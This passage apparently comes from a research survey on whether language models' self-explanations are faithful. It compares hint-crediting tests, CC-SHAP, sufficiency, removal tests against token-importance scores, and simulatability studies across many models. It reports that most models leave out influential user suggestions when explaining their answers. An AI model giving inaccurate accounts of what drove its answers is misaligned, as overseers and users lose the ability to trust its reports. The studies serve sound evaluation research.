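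The researchers also ran each question four times without the suggestion. They classified a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in the four runs without it. They classified it as non-influential if the model gave a different answer when the suggestion was present, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs without it. They left out the remaining cases.

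Influential suggestions were rare. Claude Opus 5.5 had only 126 among roughly 3,400 responses, so a model that always wrote "none" would have been right about 96% of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it doesn't. For GPT-5.5, this is (55% + 77%) / 2 = 0.66. Always writing "none", always crediting the user and guessing at random all score 0.50.

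| Model | Influential cases | Credited when influential | Credited when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 270 | 55% | 23% | **0.66** |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 396 | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 266 | 19% | 5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 298 | 20% | 9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 207 | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 237 | 16% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 191 | 11% | 3% | 0.54 |
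| Claude Opus 5.5 | 126 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 225 | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 282 | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 184 | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the models usually left the user's influence out of the final line of their responses. The rest of the response disclosed it in at most 3% of the sampled cases where the final line didn't. GPT-5 mini instead credited the user too often. It did so about as often when the suggestion made no difference as when it changed the answer, and in about two thirds of the cases where it had rejected the suggestion.

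GPT-5.5 did best, but its statements crediting the user are still hard to interpret. The figures in the table imply that the user's suggestion had changed the answer in only about one in six of these cases, because suggestions that didn't change the answer were far more common than those that did.

Whether a model credits information in its explanation can also depend on where the information comes from. When Zhou and colleagues put an answer key in the system prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro credited it in 92% of the cases where the key influenced its answer and in none of the others. When the system prompt instead contained a neutral note stating the answer, Gemini credited the note almost every time, whether or not the note influenced its answer. GPT-5 never credited the answer key, but that result rests on only eight cases where the key influenced its answer.

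Part of the problem could be the instruction, which didn't define what it means for an answer to "depend on" something. A model that considered the suggestion and then rejected it might reasonably name it. Zhou and colleagues tried a stricter wording on three open-weight models, asking them to name only information whose removal would have changed their answer. Only one improved, and only slightly. The researchers got much better results by training open-weight models on the measured effects of removing information.

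The test also counts a suggestion as non-influential if it only made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway. Users can find out whether a suggestion changed an answer far more reliably by running the question again without it than by asking the model. A single extra run matched the four-run classification with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is slightly inflated because the extra run was one of the four.

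### Length and model size

Siegel and colleagues inserted single words instead of hints, a method that Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether "An older man is outdoors" follows from a description of a man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building. It gave a probability of 0.2% to "entailment", the label meaning that the statement follows. Adding "greyish" before "building" raised the probability to 93.8%. The model's explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it didn't mention "greyish".

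The original version of this test used only words that changed the answer and counted how often the explanation mentioned them. Siegel and colleagues also include words that did not change the answer, to penalise explanations that mention everything. They compute the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

However, the correlation depends heavily on how many of the inserted words change the model's answer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen's answer. The invented numbers below show how this imbalance affects two styles of explanation.

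| Explanations | Mention words that mattered | Mention words that didn't | Correlation if 2% of words matter | Correlation if half matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 5% | **0.27** | 0.50 |
| Long | 90% | 40% | 0.14 | **0.52** |

When few words matter, long explanations do worse than short ones because nearly all the words they mention are irrelevant. A user who compares two models this way may really be comparing the length of their explanations.

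Siegel and colleagues avoid this with a measure called F-AUROC. They ask for explanations of five different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they plot the share of relevant words mentioned against the share of irrelevant words mentioned, then measure the area under the line joining the points. An area of 0.5 means the mentions carry no information, and 1 is perfect. With only the two styles in the table, the area is 0.83.

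Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families, although F-AUROC applies only to the 41 that can follow instructions about length. Within each family, the larger models scored higher, and scores rose with accuracy on the task. They used three datasets of everyday reasoning, where the model's real reason is usually also the one that sounds best. They caution that the results may not hold when a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

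Their check is also fairly crude because it only looks for the inserted word or another form of it. It would reject an explanation that used a synonym and accept one in which the model called the word irrelevant.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other, rather than faithfulness. A model's answer and explanation could agree even if entirely separate parts of its network produced them, and could contradict each other even if the same parts produced both. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that nobody can judge faithfulness without looking inside the model.

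They also found that the tests give conflicting results. They ran eight existing tests on 11 open-weight models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On sentence pairs, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 often scored 0% or 100% because its output didn't change when the tests changed its input.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the input that contribute to the answer with those that contribute to the explanation. It works as follows:

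1. Estimate each input token's Shapley value for the answer, and divide it by the sum of the absolute values: r_j = φ_j / Σ_i |φ_i|.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation, and average the results for each input token.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose "boring", "dull" and "photography" contribute 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1 to the label, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the explanation. The cosine similarity is (0.15 + 0.08 − 0.05) / (0.65 × 0.62), or about 0.45. The score is low because "photography" counted slightly against the label but contributed most to the explanation.

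For post-hoc explanations on sentence pairs, average scores ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, so the models relied on quite different tokens for their explanations than for their answers. The chat version of Mistral 7B scored 0.18, compared with −0.08 for the version without chat training, and the Llama 2 models showed a similar difference. Each example took about four minutes. Admoni, Amir and colleagues later made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, and also found that the features behind an answer often differ from those its explanation emphasises.

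Nguyen and colleagues point out that CC-SHAP doesn't examine what the explanation says. The explanation "I ignored the word 'boring'" would probably draw heavily on "boring" and could score well even if it were false. An accurate explanation could also score badly, because writing a sentence about the plot requires the word "plot", whether or not that word affected the label. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves say that CC-SHAP still measures self-consistency, though they consider it a step closer to the model's inner workings.

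The objection matters less when we ask what the output depended on. Zhou and colleagues define influence as a change in the model's answer, which we can measure by running the model again, and make no claim about introspection. An explanation that a suggestion made no difference is wrong if removing the suggestion changes the answer, regardless of which parts of the network produced the explanation. The objection is much stronger for claims about the computation, such as "outweighs" in the film review's explanation.

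Parcalabescu and Frank also saw an advantage in consistency tests that use token probabilities instead of comparing texts. Siegel and colleagues found that using probabilities makes little difference to overall results. Their correlation uses only the text of the answers, but it explained 92% of the variance in an earlier version based on probabilities. Such tests can therefore be used with services that return only text.

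### Does the explanation contain enough information?

An explanation can mention a real cause and still leave out others that the answer needed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore extend the idea of sufficiency from token scores to free text, and ask whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the output. Free text doesn't specify which words to keep, so they have the model itself write alternative inputs:

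1. The model answers a question and explains the answer.
2. Given the explanation, the model writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
3. The model answers those inputs, and the researchers compare the new answers with the original one.

Suppose the explanation for the film review mentions only the criticism of the plot. The model might then write "The plot is thin, but everything else is superb" and label it "positive". The explanation is insufficient because it leaves out the criticism of the dialogue.

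Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one collection of inputs and insufficient for another if the model's output can vary among inputs that share that explanation. When the model chose the inputs itself, which they consider a favourable setting, its explanations were still generally insufficient. These results agreed with tests that change specific features of the input, where such tests were possible.

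A high score is less informative than a low one. An explanation that said only "the review is negative" would probably score high, since the model would write other negative reviews and label them "negative", but it wouldn't show which words mattered.

Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak relationship between sufficiency and model size, while Siegel and colleagues found a clear benefit from size. Parcalabescu and Frank saw no trend, but they tested far fewer examples and models. The results of the two larger studies are compatible because they concern different failures. A larger model may be more likely to mention a word like "greyish" when it changes the answer, but still leave out much of what the answer depended on.

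## Which finds the words that mattered: scores or the model's own answer

To compare the two kinds of explanation, we can ask a model which words led to its answer and compute token-importance scores for the same answer. We then delete the words each method picks as most important, the same number for each, and see which deletion changes the answer more. Researchers have run several versions of this test since 2023. The scores usually did better, but the difference ranged from very large to none, and in one study the model's own explanations did better.

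### An early tie

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* compared ChatGPT's own word ratings with scores from leave-one-out and LIME on 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT labelled each sentence, wrote its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and rated every word from −1 to 1. The researchers had no access to ChatGPT's token probabilities, so they used the written confidence both to compute the scores and to test them.

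In the table, the first number in each cell is for a prompt that asked for the explanation before the label, and the second is for a prompt that asked for the label first.

| Measure | Leave-one-out | LIME | ChatGPT's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.17 / **0.27** | **0.19** / **0.27** |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.26 / 0.23 | **0.22** / **0.20** | 0.25 / 0.22 |
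| Labels flipped by deleting the top word (higher is better) | **18%** / **14%** | 13% / 10% | 16% / 7% |
| Share of words deleted before the label flips (lower is better) | 0.57 / 0.64 | **0.50** / **0.56** | 0.55 / **0.56** |

LIME leads slightly overall, but most of the gaps are tiny. With 100 sentences, the difference between 16% and 13% is three sentences. Leave-one-out flipped the most labels with a single deletion, which is unsurprising because it chooses its top word by that kind of deletion. The table has no row for random words, so it doesn't show how much better than chance any method was.

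The tie may be due to the test. ChatGPT preferred round numbers such as 0.5 and 0.75, so an 18-word sentence had on average about three different ratings when the explanation came first, and six when the label came first. The researchers had to order equally rated words at random. Deleting one word also seldom changed the written confidence. As a result, the correlation between a word's score and the effect of deleting it was within 0.03 of zero for all three methods, even for leave-one-out, whose scores are defined by that effect.

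The three methods chose quite different words despite their similar results. The paper suggests that either the tests were too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones, or all three methods gave mediocre explanations. But ChatGPT's ratings came with the label in a single response, while LIME needed an average of 183 runs and about 20 minutes per sentence.

### Models that give the same answer whatever the text says

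Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found a more basic problem with removal tests. They tested three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the e-SNLI dataset), checking claims against evidence (FEVER), and identifying a person's medical profession from a short biography. People had already marked the important words in each text. The researchers required each explanation to name as many words as people had marked, then masked the named words and counted how often the label changed.

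On the sentence pairs, the models were right 31% to 38% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the three labels. Llama 2 and Llama 3 answered "entailment" for over 80% of the pairs. When the researchers masked every word of the text, none of Mistral's or Llama 2's labels changed. Even a perfect list of important words would have a flip rate of about zero with such a model. Fayyaz and colleagues think this label bias probably explains why earlier studies, including the one by Madsen and colleagues, found that faithfulness varied widely between models and tasks.

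To reduce the bias, they fine-tuned each model on each task. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3-8B's labels that flipped, before and after this training.

| Words masked | Sentence pairs, before | After | Claims, before | After | Biographies, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model | 15.3 | 22.3 | 1.3 | 11.3 | **36.9** | 16.1 |
| Top attention weights | 21.3 | 29.7 | 17.3 | 11.3 | 21.6 | 10.7 |
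| Top gradient saliency | 22.0 | 45.0 | **17.7** | 12.3 | 27.0 | 15.2 |
| Top input times gradient | **22.7** | **46.0** | 16.3 | **14.0** | 28.8 | **18.8** |
| Random | 18.0 | 28.3 | 12.7 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Marked by people | 24.0 | 51.0 | 1.3 | 18.0 | 40.5 | 22.3 |
| The whole text | 79.0 | 81.3 | 1.3 | 29.7 | 67.6 | 73.2 |

After fine-tuning, input times gradient beat the self-explanations in all nine combinations of model and task, and gradient saliency did so in eight. Attention beat them in five and tied in two. The lead was large on the sentence pairs and small on the other tasks. For Llama 3 on the claims, for example, the gap between 14.0% and 11.3% is eight of 300 examples.

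On the sentence pairs, the words that the fine-tuned Llama 3 named did worse than random words, and so did Mistral's. One possible reason is that the models sometimes named too few words, or words that weren't in the text, so the researchers masked fewer words than in the random selections. Fine-tuning may also have damaged the models' ability to explain, because agreement between Llama 3's words and the words people had marked fell from 43 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 100, where random words scored 27. The result is therefore most relevant to models trained for a single labelling task, and a general chatbot may explain itself better.

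The biographies allow a comparison without fine-tuning, because the original models already identified 83% to 90% of the professions correctly. The words Llama 3 picked flipped 36.9% of the labels, compared with 28.8% for input times gradient. But the best gradient scores flipped more labels than the model's own picks for Mistral (30.3% against 19.3%) and Llama 2 (37.4% against 20.6%).

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3's bias made the masking test misleading on the claims. Masking the evidence that people had marked flipped 1.3% of its labels, the same as masking the whole text, while masking random words flipped 12.7%. The test can't be used to rank explanations if random words score higher than the evidence. Masking the whole text before any such comparison can reveal this problem, and if the label rarely changes, a different target or model would be a better choice.

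Flip rates also can't be compared across models. On the biographies, masking the words on nearly every list flipped fewer of Llama 3's labels after fine-tuning than before, although the model had become more accurate. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to use more clues, so enough of them remained after the masking.

After fine-tuning, removing the words people had marked flipped more labels than removing those picked by any explanation in seven of the nine combinations, and tied for first in another. On tasks like these, careful readers who have never used the model can apparently find the words that affect its output better than gradients or the model can. So a self-explanation that passes a removal test here may only show that the model uses the text much as people do.

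### Do larger models name better words?

In their first comparison, *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested two Gemma models and Llama 3, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models classified 200 food recall titles by hazard type and 200 film review excerpts by sentiment, then named the most important phrases. The researchers compared these phrases with gradient and attention scores, and masked the text a fifth at a time, starting with either the most or the least important tokens. They concluded that the phrases can match human judgement but do not fully and accurately follow the model's decision process.

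In their later study, *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. They again found the phrases plausible but not faithful, and suggested that the model guesses them based on its training data. They had more success asking the model to edit the text so that the label would change. Many such edits fail, so they generated several varied attempts and kept the ones that worked when they ran the model again. This method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

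Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared scores with self-explanations on news summaries, using the small Granite-3.3-8B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3. They numbered the pieces of each article and asked the model to list the numbers in order of importance to its summary, which is easier than copying out words. They then deleted pieces in the model's order or in the order given by their MExGen scores, until a fifth of the tokens were gone. The table shows the area under the curve of output change, where higher is better.

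| Articles | Model | Output measured by | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | Log probability | **18.9** | **18.9** | 9.5 |
| CNN/DM | Granite-3.3 | Log probability | **17.3** | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | Text (BARTScore) | **15.4** | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| CNN/DM | Granite-3.3 | Text (BARTScore) | **11.9** | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | Text (BARTScore) | **12.7** | 12.3 | 10.5 |
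| CNN/DM | DeepSeek-V3 | Text (BARTScore) | **14.1** | 13.5 | 13.5 |

C-LIME beat the model's own ranking in every row, but its lead depended heavily on how the researchers measured the output. For Granite on XSUM, C-LIME's result was twice that of the model's own ranking with log probability, but only about a quarter higher with BARTScore. The researchers used the same measure to compute the scores and to test them, which gives the scores an advantage. The request to the model didn't specify which kind of change its ranking should predict.

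DeepSeek-V3's ranking came much closer to the scores than Granite's did on CNN/DM, with a gap of 0.6 instead of 3.0. The difference was smaller on XSUM, where DeepSeek's gap was 2.2 and Granite's was 3.0. Two models are too few to attribute the difference to size, but a strong model's ranking can evidently be quite good. On CNN/DM, DeepSeek's single reply did at least as well as leave-one-out, which needed a separate run for every piece it scored.

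### Scores that land on the instructions

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, compared self-explanations with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output's logit among the input tokens. They used two labelling tasks, one of which was sentiment. Early versions of the paper reported that the two were about equally faithful, but the latest version reports that self-explanations are more faithful. Two details of the comparison affect how to read this result.

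LRP often gave its highest scores to the markers that open the text. It has to distribute the whole logit across the prompt, which contains much more than the text to be labelled. Transformers also tend to attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is, so relevance can collect there. Instructions can get high scores for a different reason. "Answer positive or negative" makes "negative" a likely reply to any review, so those words do contribute to its logit.

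Such scores may be correct, but they partly explain why the model wrote a label at all, while a user usually wants to know why it chose this label over the other. Suppose a map of the film review prompt gives 5.0 to the opening marker, 2.1 to "negative" in the instruction, 1.0 to "boring" and 0.85 to "dull". A test that deletes the top two tokens will leave the review untouched and may break the instruction. If the test can delete only words from the review but still picks the top two from the whole prompt, it will delete nothing. A self-explanation avoids the problem because the request is for words from the review.

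The map above would do much better if the test ranked only the review's words, since "boring" and "dull" would then come first. Explaining why the model chose "negative" over "positive" should also help. Researchers who do neither may be testing their setup instead of how well the scoring method finds important words.

The second detail is the order of the words. A self-explanation may be an unordered list, but a removal test deletes words one after another. The self-explanations led only when Brandl and Eberle reordered the named words by their measured effect on the model, and they did worse in random order.

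An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model names "photography", "dull" and "boring". The table shows how far the probability of "negative" has fallen after each deletion.

| Order of deletion | After one word | After two | After three | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| photography, dull, boring | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| boring, dull, photography | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.43** |

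Both rows use the same three words, but the better order doubles the result. Finding that order requires running the model on altered text, so the reordered list is partly a removal-based explanation. The comparison still suggests that a model can be good at picking out the right words even if it ranks them poorly.

### Letting the model choose what to delete

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) turned this division of labour into a method. Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. For example, records for a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750 look similar, but the model numbers show they are different cameras.

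The researchers first compared self-explanations with two existing scoring methods on ten datasets. Lemon adapts LIME to pairs of records, masking or replacing parts of them. CERTA looks for another record that would change the answer and copies its values into the original record until the answer flips. It scores each field by the estimated probability that changing that field was necessary for the flip.

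They tested each explanation by removing between 10% and 90% of the record's fields, starting with the most important, and measuring the model's accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The table shows the average area under the resulting curve for explanations that scored whole fields. A smaller area is better, because accuracy should fall quickly when the important fields are missing.

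| Explanation | ChatGPT-5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ratings, plain request | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Model's ratings, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Model's ratings, after ten worked examples | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Lemon | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| CERTA | **0.03** | **0.04** | **0.03** |

Lemon and CERTA did clearly better, including when the explanations scored single words. But one artificial dataset, with 210 fields in each pair of records, strongly affects the averages. Without it, ChatGPT-5's average with worked examples falls from 0.15 to 0.09, and Lemon's from 0.08 to 0.05.

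Some of the published results also appear to contain a copying error. For Lemon, CERTA and their hybrid versions, all 40 of Llama's results for single words are identical to its results for whole fields, and ChatGPT-5's results for single words are identical to Claude's for whole fields. The scoring methods still have a clear advantage without these duplicates, in ChatGPT-5's results for whole fields and Claude's for single words.

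The models' ratings changed a lot with the form of the request. Teofili and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement between pairs of prompts averaged 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5 but only 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. They also asked for ratings of single words and averaged them by field. The resulting ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking of whole fields, and average agreement was at most 0.09 for any model and prompt. A user who asks about fields and then about words may get two incompatible explanations of the same answer.

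Claude's ratings also scored far worse when its answer was wrong, unless the prompt contained worked examples. This result is hard to interpret, because the test gives higher scores for a loss of accuracy and these answers were wrong from the start. If the result holds, it would be a serious weakness, because people are most likely to want explanations of errors.

The combined method, Ellmer, works as follows:

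1. Ask the model to rate the fields or words, using all three prompts.
2. Keep those that appear most often among the top-rated ones. The default is half the fields, or five words.
3. Run Lemon or CERTA on these alone. If their scores add up to less than 0.5, add more fields or words and repeat.

Ellmer combined with CERTA scored 0.03 for ChatGPT-5, 0.06 for Llama and 0.05 for Claude on whole fields, close to CERTA alone and much better than the self-explanations. According to Teofili and colleagues, the combination uses as little as a tenth of the resources that CERTA needs alone.

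The model may fail to name something that mattered. For example, a search guided by Qwen3-8B's explanation for choosing *Phineas and Ferb* would have missed the show's position in the list. Testing a few parts of the prompt that the model did not name would reduce this risk with little extra work.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost every part of the comparison, as the table shows.

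| Study | How it computed scores | What it deleted or masked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* | Deleting words | Words in order, with many ties | No clear winner |
| Fayyaz and colleagues | Gradients and attention | As many words as people had marked | Gradients won after fine-tuning |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Deleting pieces of text | Up to a fifth of the tokens | Scores won, once narrowly |
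| Brandl and Eberle | LRP | The model's words, ordered by measured effect | Self-explanations won |
| Teofili and colleagues | Masking or replacing values | 10% to 90% of fields or words | Scores won clearly |

One explanation for the scores' success is that removal tests favour methods that work by removing text. This must have helped in the studies by Monteiro Paes and Teofili, which scored words and tested the scores in similar ways. But it can't be the whole explanation, because gradient scores are computed without deleting text and still beat the self-explanations in the study by Fayyaz and colleagues.

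The comparison also depends on the scoring method. On the biographies, the words the original Llama 3 named did better than all three kinds of scores, but their lead over attention was almost twice their lead over input times gradient. Testing against attention alone would have made self-explanations look much better. A result for one scoring method is therefore weak evidence about scores in general.

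Self-explanations also lose information when researchers convert them into scores. Randl and colleagues gave every token in a phrase the model named the same high score and every other token the same tiny one. If the phrase covers 5% of the text and the first step masks 20%, three quarters of the masked tokens are random. Fayyaz and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of words in advance, but they took that number from human annotations, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

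The model's skill affects the results for both the computed scores and the model's own answer. A model that labels almost everything "entailment" makes any explanation look useless, and one that follows instructions poorly may name words that aren't in the text. Both problems should be less severe for a strong model like DeepSeek-V3, which may be one reason its ranking came so close to the computed scores.

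How a study measures change also matters. Flip rates miss any change that leaves the label the same, and ChatGPT's written confidence often didn't change when a word was missing. Log probability registers much smaller effects, and scores had their largest lead with this measure. A tie on a less sensitive measure may only mean that the test couldn't detect the difference.

Overall, the results favour well-chosen scores for finding the words an output depended on, especially with small models and when log probabilities are available. A capable model's own list of important words can be a good first guess, but it needs a removal test before anyone relies on it.

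### Models that reason before answering

These comparisons provide little evidence about models that write a long chain of thought before answering. Brandl and Eberle tested Qwen3, which can reason this way, but turned its thinking mode off. Most of the other open-weight models were small and had no such mode. Teofili and colleagues did ask for step-by-step reasoning in one of their prompts, which made the ratings slightly less faithful on whole fields but more faithful on single words for ChatGPT-5 and Llama.

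The removal test is also ambiguous for reasoning models. In the earlier problem about Ana's pens, deleting the statement about the boxes may barely affect the answer if we keep the model's written reasoning. But if the model has to reason again without the statement, it can no longer work out the answer.

A self-explanation that names the boxes would fail the first test but pass the second. The second test is closer to what most users mean when they ask whether a statement mattered, but it needs many runs of both versions of the prompt because the reasoning can vary between runs of the same prompt.

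## Which explanation better predicts what the model will do

A removal test needs a list of words or passages to delete, so it can't score an explanation like "The criticism outweighs the praise". But we can show an observer either that sentence or a token map and ask what the model will do with a different input. A better explanation should improve the observer's prediction more. This property, called simulatability, lets us compare token maps directly with written explanations.

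### Measuring the gain

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer, or a researcher computes scores for it.
2. A predictor, which is a person or another language model, reads the question and the answer, and predicts how the model will answer a second question.
3. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
4. The researchers run the model on the second question and check both predictions.

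Suppose the second input is a review with the same criticism as the first but much stronger praise for the photography. Someone who knows only that the model labelled the first review "negative" might expect the label to change. If they are also told that plot and dialogue affect the model's label far more than photography does, they would have reason to predict "negative" again, and running the model would show whether they are right.

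The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues divide this by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

For example, explanations by Claude Opus 4.5 raised the predictors' accuracy from 74.00% to 81.38%. That is a gain of 7.38 percentage points out of a possible 26, or a normalized gain of 28.4%. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations raised accuracy by more, 8.06 points, but the normalized gain was the same because the predictors started from a lower accuracy of 71.62%.

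A normalized gain of 1 means the explanations corrected every wrong prediction, 0 means they made no difference overall, and a negative value means they made predictions less accurate overall. The measure is unstable when predictors already do well. If they are right 95% of the time without explanations, a change of one percentage point in accuracy changes the normalized gain by 0.2.

### A highlighted sentence against a chain of thought

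In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used this test to compare token-importance scores with self-explanations. Three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and the models could reply "NA". Hong and Roth built 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. GPT-5-mini was the predictor.

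The researchers used MExGen to score sentences and words. A predictor that reads text can't easily use a table of numbers, so they put the top-scoring word or sentence into a fixed template. For the question "Who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805?", the token version listed "Arthur" as the most important token, and the sentence version quoted a whole sentence about the engineer Arthur Woolf. A hybrid version included both, and for a fourth version GPT-4o-mini rewrote the result as more fluent prose.

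The models also explained their own answers, either afterward or by reasoning step by step beforehand. The table shows the gain in exact match, in percentage points. A prediction is an exact match if it is the same as the model's real answer, ignoring formatting. The last column gives the average length for Llama.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
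| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 36 |
| Top sentence and token | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 45 |
| Scores rewritten as prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 31 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 26 |
| Chain of thought | **24.0** | **18.4** | **22.3** | 31 |

Chain of thought helped the predictor most, followed by the top highlighted sentence, while a single token didn't help. Length doesn't explain the ranking, because Llama's chains of thought were slightly shorter than the highlighted sentences. The chains of thought corrected 332 of the predictor's answers and made 43 correct answers wrong.

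On these numbers, computed scores predict the model's behavior better than post-hoc self-explanations but worse than written reasoning. However, the gains in prediction may have little to do with how the models work.

### Did the predictor learn about the model or the passage?

The second question in each pair was a different one about the same passage, rather than a small edit of the first. In one pair, the first question is "What did the Islamic State proclaim itself in 2015?", which has no answer because the passage gives the year as 2014. The second is about what type of group it is. Knowing what the passage contains helps much more in predicting the model's second answer than knowing why it gave its first.

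The prompts in the paper's appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and, where there is one, the explanation, although the paper says the predictor also sees the passage. If those prompts are complete, any explanation that quotes the passage gives the predictor facts it would otherwise lack. One of the paper's examples fits this reading. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would date the founding of an "Office of Eastern Medicine" to 1890. When GPT-5-mini was given the chain of thought, which mentioned that the passage described only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted "NA".

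It would also explain why the rewritten scores did poorly. The sentence about Woolf includes an invention he made in 1804 to reduce heating and cooling in the engine. The rewritten version keeps only the 1805 patent, which explains the first answer but doesn't help with a question about 1804. The average gain rose from 13.8 points with one sentence from the passage to 16.9 with three.

Hong and Roth checked whether any sentence from the passage would help as much. For Llama, a random sentence gave a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-scoring one, so the scores picked out something useful. But this doesn't show that the predictor learned anything specific to Llama. The top-scoring sentence probably contained the answer to the first question, and if the two questions often concerned the same part of the passage, it would often contain the second answer too. A sentence chosen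 by a person or by another model would have been a stricter comparison.

They ran this kind of comparison for chain of thought by giving the predictor one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers. The table shows the gains in exact match.

| Whose reasoning | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's | **24.0** | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral's | 19.0 | **18.4** | 21.8 |
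| Qwen's | 22.8 | 17.4 | **22.3** |

Each model's own reasoning predicted its answers best, but another model's reasoning gave about 90% of the gain on average. On a second measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, Mistral's reasoning predicted Qwen's answers slightly better than Qwen's own did. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the task, which any of the three models could supply.

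The highlighted sentence also did much worse with a different predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's answers, the gain from the highlighted sentence was only 3.9 points, compared with 1.6 for post-hoc explanations and 17.9 for chain of thought. The sentence's lead over post-hoc explanations shrank from almost 14 points to about 2.

In another experiment, Hong and Roth trained a small student model to imitate the answers of each larger model, with or without the larger model's explanations as extra training material. They then tested the student on the second questions, giving it the passage but no explanation. Training on top sentences changed the student's accuracy by −1.0, 0.0 and 0.2 points for the three models. Training on chains of thought raised it by 15.3 points for Llama but only 3.3 for Mistral, for which post-hoc explanations raised it by 4.3. We would expect top sentences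 not to help here if they had previously helped mainly by revealing the passage, although the student may simply have been bad at learning from them.

### Eighteen models and small changes to the input

Mayne, Kang and colleagues avoided the problem of unrelated questions by using two similar inputs. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, for example of a heart patient or an employee who might leave a company. The second input was another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. If a model explains its diagnosis by the patient's age, a record with a different age can test that explanation.

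They object to more distant questions because predicting the answers requires knowledge that the explanation isn't meant to contain. In an example they cite, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether it will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, we need to know what weight it attributes to a dollar bill. The same objection applies to Hong and Roth's question pairs.

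The test covered 18 models, with 1,000 pairs from each dataset and five language models as predictors. Every model's self-explanations helped the predictors on average. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. It rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend with size among the proprietary models.

Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% with one. An explanation's measured value depends on which predictor reads it. Explanations raised accuracy by only about 5 points for the two strongest predictors, which made this mistake least often to begin with, and by 11 or 12 points for the other three.

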